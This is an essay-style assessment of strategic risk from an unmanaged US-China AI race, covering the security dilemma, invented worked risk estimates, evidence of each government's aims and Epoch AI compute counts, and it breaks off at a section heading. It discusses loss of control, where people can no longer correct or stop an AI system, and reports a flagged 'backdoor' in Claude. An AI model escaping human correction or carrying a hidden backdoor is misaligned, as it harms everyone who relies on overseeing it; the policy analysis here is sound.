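# Strategic risk from an unmanaged AI race between the United States and China

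## What an assessment of the race has to answer

The United States and China build the world's most advanced AI systems, and each government regards AI as critical to its contest with the other. They compete to train frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time), to own the chips and data centres that run them, and to use them militarily. An *AI race* is a competition in which each side's pace depends on its belief that the other may get ahead. An *unmanaged race* has no agreed limits, no shared warning procedures and no checks that either side can rely on. *Strategic risk* is the chance of harm large enough to threaten a state's survival, its independence or the peace between great powers.

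After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. In September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view in November that the dialogue on "superintelligence" should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings while the competition continues. (Since September, US officials have used "superintelligence", "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI in general. Researchers use the word only for AI far more capable than people in nearly all domains.) The alert system doesn't limit what either side may build or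 give either a way to check on the other.

### Whether "race" is the right word

Many scholars dislike the term "arms race" for AI. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied a strict definition, under which rivalry drives military spending up by more than 10 percent a year, against a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent, and concluded that AI doesn't meet it. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That figure is old, but the term still wouldn't fit if private money were added, since most of that money doesn't go into weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found broad agreement that "technology race" fits the whole better because AI is a general-purpose technology, though an arms race in military applications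 could form part of it.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI development is not a race, because it has no finish line and the leader's discoveries leak to the follower. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later.

A definition based on beliefs survives these objections because it requires neither a finish line nor a sharp rise in defence spending. It does require evidence of what both sides believe, and for China that evidence is thin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. It adds that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if the United States were racing. It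 also warns that China may start racing if it comes to believe American claims that a race is under way.

### Who acts

In Washington, Trump sets policy and Bessent leads the delegation to the dialogue, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to make the US military an "AI-first" force, according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the US models and also sell to the Pentagon. In Beijing, the actors are Xi, the armed forces, companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and a set of regulators with real powers. China requires developers to register and test their models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes China's AI rules as the most extensive in the world.

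An assessment has to establish who makes the decisions in each country and who the rival thinks makes them. American companies have their own timetables and rivalries, and some of what looks like national strategy is one firm trying to ship before another. Chinese analysts may still see it as national strategy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

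### The security dilemma

A driver who worries about crashes buys a heavier car. This makes the driver safer but everyone who might collide with that car a little less safe, so some of them buy heavier cars too. Although nobody meant any harm, after a few rounds they have all spent more, none of them has an advantage over the others, and cyclists are worse off.

The political scientist Robert Jervis described this pattern among states in 1978 as the *security dilemma*: steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and both can end up worse off. Scharre repeats a question from Charles Glaser, another scholar of the subject, about why a state should mind that its rival feels less secure. The harm comes from what the rival does in response. The rival's insecurity is sometimes no problem in itself, because a nervous rival may be easier to deter.

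Suppose one army lets software pick targets in seconds where officers used to take minutes. The other army must do the same or lose any exchange of fire, even if the software chooses targets poorly. Both armies then have less control over their own forces, and neither has gained an advantage. Stock exchanges have had a similar problem with "flash crashes", in which automated trading drives prices down faster than people can react. Regulators now force a halt in trading when this happens, but states have no regulator above them that could do the same.

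AI makes the dilemma worse in part because capability is hard to measure. Satellites can find missile silos, but progress in AI lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, as Sarah Kreps writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. But Miles Brundage points out in the same volume that training a frontier model takes specialised chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity, all of which outsiders can observe. An assessor can therefore estimate a rival's compute (the computing capacity available to train and run models) fairly well, but will find it much harder to estimate what the rival does with it.

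Civilian and military uses also look alike. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer fix them or an intruder exploit them. Jervis argued that states assume the worst when they can't tell defensive steps from offensive ones. Sheehan applies the same reasoning to safety, arguing that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing and guardrails will assume it has abandoned caution.

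Kreps argues, unusually, that if ambiguity causes miscalculation, then a long, murky approach to AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people) is more dangerous than a quick and visible one. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because people in a hurry cut corners. Kreps's argument assumes moderate transparency, with published test results and visible computing power, but a race gives both sides a reason to end that transparency. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up alone may put itself at a disadvantage. The argument is still a fair warning against assuming that slower always means safer.

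Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can start one. Each side sees the other's investment as proof of hostile intent and invests in response. A risk assessment that exaggerates a rival's ambitions can likewise become one of the reasons the rival adopts them.

### Three dangers, and who bears them

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in a race to AGI or superintelligence.

One danger is being overtaken. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. This danger falls only on the loser. It also dominates official talk in Washington. Bessent named it in June 2026, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

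Another risk is war. A race pushes armed forces to automate, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons. It also makes it harder to tell which side is stronger and feeds the fear that the balance of power is about to shift. In the extreme, this could tempt a state into a preventive attack, to stop a rival from becoming too strong later. War would harm both sides, as well as bystanders such as Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

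The last is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, contain or stop an AI system. A race leaves less time to learn how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and the secrecy it brings makes it harder for the two countries to work on the problem together. Loss of control would endanger both countries and the rest of the world, whoever built the system.

Going faster, the obvious remedy for being overtaken, tends to worsen the other two dangers. Arbel and Tokson quote Hegseth openly accepting this trade-off by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ranks a danger to one side above a danger to both. That could still be the right choice if losing the race meant subjugation and if loss of control were unlikely, but judging this depends on what one believes about the technology.

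*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts those beliefs into three groups. The *dominance* doctrine holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The *extinction* doctrine holds that humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably does not survive, or never recovers its position. The *replacement* doctrine holds that AI takes over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation. Believers in dominance and extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance, but disagree about whether its makers can control it. Someone who holds the replacement view will see being overtaken as a loss of markets and influence, and will give very little weight to loss of control. Many disputes about the race are disputes between these doctrines, so an assessment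 is hard to check if it doesn't state which doctrine it is based on.

War is a partial exception, since a false belief can lead to it. Patell and Guest doubt that AI could give one country a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, but they point out that a government that feared such an advantage might attack anyway.

### The chain to test

The claim that the race creates strategic risk combines four claims, each building on the one before. The first is that rivalry shortens the time each side allows for caution. The second is that dangerous capabilities then arrive sooner in cyberattack, military automation, AI that does AI research, and new weapons. The third is that oversight falls behind these capabilities, and the fourth is that harm follows. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

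Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, show how to take such a chain apart, on the neighbouring question of whether smaller wars lead to great-power war. One of their models multiplies four factors:

*rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance that this escalates × chance that de-escalation fails*

The Cold War shows why the last factor belongs there. The superpowers backed opposing sides in one war after another but never fought a great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to crisis management that was sometimes only barely successful. A model that left out crisis management would have predicted a third world war several times. Oversight is the corresponding factor in the AI chain, and it is just as easy to leave out.

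Kempkey and colleagues decline to quantify the risk of loss of control because they think the numbers would be falsely precise. They ask whether evidence or analogy supports each link, how bad the outcome would be, and whether the factor under study adds risk beyond what other causes already create. They caution that "likely to increase" indicates the direction of a change but not its size. They also flag causes that contribute to several pathways, because an assessor who adds up the pathways may count the same cause twice.

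The question that assessments of the AI race most often skip is whether rivalry between the United States and China adds to the risk. Brundage reports that by 2025 companies gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months, and attributes part of the change to competition. This is good evidence of haste, but much of the competition is between American companies and would continue without China.

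### Managed against unmanaged

The risk of the race is therefore the risk under unmanaged competition minus the risk under managed competition, which is only part of the total risk from AI. Arbel and Tokson think that framing AI development as a race undermines safety, but they expect that without this framing development would continue and firms would still face ordinary commercial pressure. Developers can also rush when they have no rival. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, whose testers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

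A hypothetical example shows how ignoring this affects an estimate. Suppose an assessor wants to estimate the chance of a particular AI catastrophe over ten years, and guesses the probability of each link in both futures.

| Link (each given the one before) | Unmanaged race | Managed competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dangerous capability arrives within ten years | 50% | 40% |
| Oversight isn't ready for it | 40% | 30% |
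| Great harm follows | 30% | 30% |
| All three together | 6% | 3.6% |

A careless report says that the race carries a 6 percent risk of catastrophe, when the race accounts for only 2.4 percentage points and the other 3.6 would exist without it. The reported risk is two and a half times the correct figure, and a government that acted on it would expect far more from an agreement than any agreement could deliver. An assessor can catch this error by removing every mention of the rival from the argument. If the argument still supports the same figure, that figure is an estimate of the danger of AI rather than of the risk the race adds.

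Managing the race could also increase some risks. It might lower the risk of war and of losing control of AI, but raise the risk that a country that keeps to the limits is overtaken by one that cheats. An assessment therefore has to compare the risk with and without management separately for each danger, and for each country when a danger falls on only one.

The assessor must also say what "managed" means. Brundage wants common safety and security standards, ways to verify that both sides meet them, and incentives to take part. Sheehan thinks binding, strongly enforced agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own reasons and the two exchange testing methods and warnings. Suppose that, in the invented example, Sheehan's approach doesn't change the pace of development and only cuts the chance that oversight isn't ready,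 from 40 to 35 percent. The total then falls from 6 percent to 5.25 percent, so the risk of the race, measured against that alternative, is 0.75 percentage points instead of 2.4. Two assessors could report those two figures even if they disagreed only about what diplomacy can achieve.

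## Finding out what each government wants and fears

What an agreement between Washington and Beijing could achieve depends on what each government wants and fears from AI. Outsiders can look for evidence in official texts, budgets and conduct, but each can mislead. Officials write many of their texts for foreign readers. Budgets reflect what a government can afford as well as what it wants. Conduct is harder to fake, but a single act usually has more than one possible motive.

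The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Yet the same administration let Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China, to the dismay of security experts, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. Someone who read only the plan would expect Washington to keep every useful chip out of Chinese hands. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", and selling chips to China is one way to pursue that goal.

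So the conduct is consistent with the text, but it shows that "race" may mean a contest for customers. It helps to ask the same questions about every official text: who issued it, whether it binds anyone, who was meant to read it, what it says in the original language, and whether spending or behaviour changed afterwards.

### Washington

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission only advises Congress and can't fund such a programme or order anyone to start it, so its recommendation doesn't prove what the United States wants, although people often cite it as proof.

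The Biden administration came closer to the commission's view. Transformer describes how the belief spread among Biden's officials that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Officials under Trump still spoke of a "race" but were divided in the beliefs behind it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The 2025 plan is mostly about removing regulation, building infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and getting the government to buy more AI. An assessor who combines the commission's view, the beliefs of Biden's officials and Trump's slogans will describe a position that no US government has held.

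The officials have more recently used the word "superintelligence", but this doesn't settle the question because they use it to mean AI in general. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" without specifying what there is to win.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific, telling the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." Seth reports that Bessent ranked this above safety and job losses, and thought China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. Bessent sounded different in September, eight days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, when Axios reporters Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quoted him as "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks".

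Bessent's September statement began by saying that the United States remained the leader, and it named no particular risk. In June he had argued that the American lead brought China to the negotiating table, and in September he was about to join talks himself. Both statements are consistent with wanting to stay ahead and seeing no harm in talking from that position, so his view may not have changed much. The administration had meanwhile flatly rejected calls from AI companies to slow development. In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

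There is better evidence that Washington fears misuse. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. They deal with cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious users, according to Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) gives a fair account of both governments. The order goes further than a speech, because it starts a classified process for evaluating models, focused on cyber abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process voluntary, contested and incomplete, and adds that no single agency is clearly responsible for it.

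Another American fear is dependence on Chinese technology. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that cheap, freely available Chinese models could give Beijing leverage and opportunities to spy, even if it never planned this. Citing the related worry of cybersecurity, the administration has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters.

Federal budgets are a poor guide to American aims. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. The government contributes mainly through what it permits these companies to do, so an assessor learns more from its rules, exemptions and building permits.

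### Beijing

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi told a foreign audience that AI must always be under human control and urged all sides to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to the official report reprinted in China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The second demand is an objection to American restrictions on Chinese technology. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the wording on human control and called for rules that would apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

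Xi spoke differently to his own colleagues. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and later translates the same characters as "gaining the upper hand". Nothing in the Chinese means "decisive", and a plainer version would be "seize the initiative and win the advantage". American strategists fear a "decisive strategic advantage", so a reader of the first translation could think that Xi had used their concept. Even in the plainer version, Xi was telling officials to get ahead.

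The foreign ministry tells foreigners the opposite. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson, asked about the AI race in June 2026, said contest and rivalry should not dominate AI. Where the two conflict, the instruction to officials is better evidence of what Beijing wants, because officials have to act on it. But state media published that instruction knowing that foreigners would read it.

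Most Chinese AI policy aims to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI in industry, science, public services and consumer products. Transformer finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence, and says the plan's most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with an ageing population. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country gains from these technologies by using them widely, even if another country had them first.

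Separate Chinese documents address AI safety. China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. In its *Special Edition* on the conference, Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, found the plan's safety proposals detailed but its implementation unclear. On 15 September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. It sorts AI risks more finely than the 2024 version and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

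*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the framework about loss of control and people abusing open-source models, alongside the Party's long-standing attention to the content AI systems produce. A researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the website of China's internet regulator that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. China Daily quotes a description of this as a "major leap" in thinking. But the framework is guidance rather than law, and version 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

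The rules China enforces are evidence of its regulators' priorities. In July 2026 it enforced no rules on loss of control comparable to its rules on content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that regulators still focus on keeping AI output within political limits rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and that companies treat safety as a compliance matter. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that China's technical standards for AI increasingly include political requirements.

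China has banned companies from offering virtual partners or family members to minors, which loses those companies customers. By contrast, TC260 published a 90-page research report on autonomous AI agents, which are closer to the problem of control. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes both measures.

Some of this may be a considered judgement rather than neglect. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that AGI could escape control but ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. The ranking matches what the regulators do, though it isn't government policy. Concordia covers such work in English in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and in a yearly report on the state of the field, whose 2026 edition came out in July.

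### The two sets of fears

The grades in this table are judgements about the evidence that each government holds the fear, not about whether the fear is justified.

| Fear | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by third parties | Fairly strong. The June 2026 order sets up testing of models' cyber abilities, but companies choose whether to take part. | Moderate. Sheehan and Singer found concern about abuse of open-source models, yet Xi encourages open source. |
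| Attack by the rival | Strong. Washington restricts Chinese robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. | Fairly strong. Xiao reports that a national database flagged a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its internal use. |
| Loss of control | Weak. Bessent speaks of "shared risks" but the administration rejects slowing down. | Moderate in words, weak in deeds. Xi keeps returning to human control, while regulators concentrate on content. |
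| Falling behind | Strong. Bessent calls it the biggest risk of all. | Strong. Xi told the Politburo to win the advantage, and the state is pushing for self-sufficiency in chips. |
| Domestic disorder | Weak. Bessent ranks job losses below losing the lead. | Strong. China enforces content rules and builds political requirements into technical standards. |

The fear the two governments share most closely is falling behind, but each can relieve its own fear only by making the other's worse. They differ slightly more on misuse, but it is easier to work on together, and Xiao considers it the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

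The weak grade for American fear of disorder needs a qualification, because Washington also cares about the political content of AI output, though on a far smaller scale than Beijing. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the measures accompanying the 2025 plan aimed to prevent "woke AI".

A chapter on military AI in the same collection, by the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian, is franker than most official texts. Qi writes that both sides spend more because they fear falling behind, and that both also hope new technology will change the status quo in their favour. If Qi is right, reassurance will achieve less than the security dilemma suggests, because in that model each side mostly wants to be safe.

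### Is the race to superintelligence an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has made the best-known case that the race is largely an American idea. His September 2025 article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* argued that Beijing was pursuing long-term development while Silicon Valley pursued superintelligence. He has written elsewhere that the story of a race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review article by Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, traces how the idea took hold in Washington. In his account, researchers first proposed controlling access to computing power to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users. Around 2021 and 2022, they shifted their focus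 from misuse in general to China.

American companies had reasons to promote the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its argument for training on copyrighted material. Transformer documents all of these examples.

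The companies don't agree on what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company's position suits its business, or at least its prior convictions. Some of the people involved plainly believe what they say. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and Triolo criticizes him for now trying to win it. A company can profit from a claim that is true, so its interest in the claim doesn't show that the claim is false, but independent evidence is a better guide to the threat than what the companies say.

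In China's case, the evidence mostly supports the sceptics, at least where the state is concerned. Transformer finds no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI by the American method would need. Such a project would be hard to hide, so the lack of any sign of it is meaningful evidence. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be strange if they were part of a secret national project. And Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), one of the Chinese companies most committed to AGI, had raised around $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

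China's spending is weaker evidence of what it wants than it seems. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings who testified to Congress in April 2026, attributes China's different approach partly to its limited access to computing power and capital. A country that can't buy enough chips to race will spend little on racing, even if it wants to win. There are also signs that China does want to race. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons.

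The sceptical sources are also less independent of each other than they look. The Transformer article is based on research that its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues cite both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Triolo when they conclude that China doesn't appear to be racing. Treating these works as separate confirmations would count some of the same evidence several times.

#### The reply

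The Jamestown Foundation makes the boldest counterclaim, that AGI is a top priority for the Party. Some of its evidence is good. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and adopted measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai launched an AGI programme in 2025. But Jamestown also counts the AI+ plan as evidence, although the passages it quotes are about AI agents, models for science and "AI-native" companies, and none contains the Chinese term for AGI. It also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who says that AGI is certain and superintelligence is the ultimate goal, and takes this to show what the Party-state thinks. Chinese analysts make the same mistake when they read an American company's product as national strategy.

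Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which is much less dramatic. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the term when it speaks of exploring pathways to the technology's development. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, nevertheless wrote in a collection published that June that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, disagrees. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017, but that the new plan mentions general-purpose large models separately, which suggests that the term means something else there. Qian's reading is more convincing because it explains why the drafters needed both expressions. Even so, the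 plan speaks only of exploring, and its summary doesn't mention AGI.

Qian's article gives a stronger reply than Jamestown's because it doesn't assume that Beijing has a hidden master plan. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not converted, and finds firmer belief among company heads and scientists. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said that his company is betting on three routes to AGI. The head of Z.ai describes a system that would act in the physical world and learn from the results. Many leading Chinese scientists also think AGI needs a body as well as a brain, and their ideas reach the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds a version of this view, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session where Xi spoke of winning the advantage.

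Qian's most important point is that the vocabulary may not matter. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that feeds its own experience back into training and had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. American laboratories would call both work towards self-improving AI, which many of them expect to lead to AGI. The Shanghai laboratory described its work in the language of the AI+ plan, while MiniMax said only briefly that it was near "infinite agent scaling". An analyst who searched their announcements for "recursive self-improvement", the usual American term, would miss both. By September 2026, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 had come close to the best American ones. The Wire China, which had published Ó hÉigeartaigh's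 article a year earlier, then published a reply that called it a misconception to read Beijing's focus on the economy as a lack of interest in AGI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Triolo are probably right that Beijing is not running a state race to superintelligence, and that Americans created most of the story that it is. Their argument gives weaker support to the conclusion that China isn't racing at all. Xi's words to the Politburo suggest that fear of falling behind affects China's pace too. Chinese companies, like American ones, could also reach dangerous capabilities without their government deciding to seek them. This assessment would change if there were evidence of the state pooling computing power, closing off its best models, or moving from "explore" to a target with a date.

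The story of a race can also be self-fulfilling. When Washington published its Action Plan in July 2025, experts from both countries were gathering for the conference in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very difficult for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

### Telling a fear from a bargaining position

Governments have reasons to overstate their fears when they negotiate. A government that claims to be worried about a shared danger looks responsible and can ask the other side for concessions. Its claim is more credible if it gives up money, speed or freedom of action to address the danger.

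An invented example shows why payment tells more than words. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking it equally likely that a government does or doesn't take loss of control seriously. A government that does will almost certainly speak of human control, say with a probability of 95 percent. One that doesn't will probably say the same, because it sounds good and costs nothing, so call that 80 percent. Hearing the words should then raise the assessor's estimate from 50 percent to only about 54:

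*0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54*

Now suppose the government delays an important model until it passes safety tests. Perhaps 40 percent of worried governments would do this, and 10 percent of the others. The estimated probability that the government is worried rises to 80 percent. If there is no delay, the estimate falls only to 40 percent, because most worried governments wouldn't have delayed the model either.

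A government may be sincerely afraid and still refuse to slow down because it expects its rival to take advantage. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than critics of either country tend to assume. An assessor makes this mistake by treating American inaction as proof of recklessness and Chinese inaction as prudence, or the reverse.

A government's willingness to accept a burden is evidence of a particular fear only if that fear explains the burden. China's rules for AI models burden its companies heavily, but much of this burden comes from political censorship, which the Party would want even if AI were perfectly safe, so that part should not count as evidence of concern about safety.

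It also matters who would have to make concessions under a government's proposal. Xi's demand that countries stop overstretching national security would require Washington to give up its controls on technology and Beijing to give up very little. Several people Asia Society interviewed in Shanghai wanted the United States to take Chinese companies off its restricted lists as a sign of goodwill, and some argued that the restrictions harm safety by leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. That argument could be correct, but it also suits China's bargaining position. Bessent similarly used safety as a reason for American leadership when he wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard.

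Another check is whether a government stands by a stated fear when doing so is inconvenient. In September 2026, when heads of American AI companies called for slower development, China's foreign ministry objected and warned against "fear-mongering". In the same week, a ministry spokesperson called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". Washington also rejected a slowdown. Both governments are willing to talk about losing control of AI, but so far neither has agreed to slow development because of it.

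If Bessent is right that China talks because it is behind, it should lose interest in talks as it catches up. Kimi K3 came close enough to American models to shock Silicon Valley, yet Wang Yi was still asking for joint rules in October. This is only weak evidence against Bessent, since Beijing may think it is still well behind. Xiao notes a better reason to doubt Chinese intentions. As of early September, Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue it kept asking for. A government that badly wanted protection from a particular danger would normally say what it wanted the other side to do.

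## Measuring the lead and the incentive to cut safety

Bessent has argued that China negotiates because the United States is ahead, and Trump has resisted guardrails in order to stay ahead. Judging either position requires knowing how large the lead is and what it consists of. The largest American AI site has about 18 times the computing capacity of one of the largest Chinese sites. By one measure, the best Chinese models perform about 3 percent worse than the best American ones. Both figures date from autumn 2026, and both could be right, because a model's performance depends on much more than chips.

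### Counting compute

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the power capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. AI servers give off so much heat that a building's rooftop cooling equipment is a fair guide to how much power it can use. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated a total capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings. Coloured ghosting around the fans in some images showed that they were turning, so those buildings were probably in use. Using Huawei's chip sales and assuming four months between sale and installation, Cottier and Bye estimated that three working buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

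To compare these with American chips, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. A 910C is about 0.76 H100-equivalents. By this measure, Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Cottier and Bye put this at about 7 percent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, lists 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at that site, which lowers the share to 5.5 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a fourth building at Horinger will start operating in late December, which would bring the share back to 7 percent if Colossus 2 did not grow. The ratio needs a date and preferably a range, currently 2.4 to 9.6 percent.

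The same data can also be used to measure the lag in time. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in the world had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, a size Horinger reached two years later. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028. An American site, Colossus 1, already had 200,000 in February 2025, so the lag in early 2028 would be at least three years. Other Chinese sites may be ahead of Horinger. Cottier and Bye name two that probably match or slightly exceed it.

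The size of the largest site limits what a company can train in one place, but it is a poor guide to a country's total computing capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States, a little more than twice as much, including data centres that do no AI work. Earlier published estimates for China differed 15-fold. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. This ratio doesn't measure the gap between the countries, because Nvidia also sells outside the United States and China also uses chips that Huawei doesn't make. Together, the figures suggest that China has plenty of buildings and electricity but too few good chips.

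Peak speed also overstates the performance of some chips. In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and a count of H100-equivalents doesn't account for this. It doesn't account for ownership either. Colossus 2 serves several companies, including Anthropic, so its whole capacity shouldn't be attributed to one model.

### What the export rules let through

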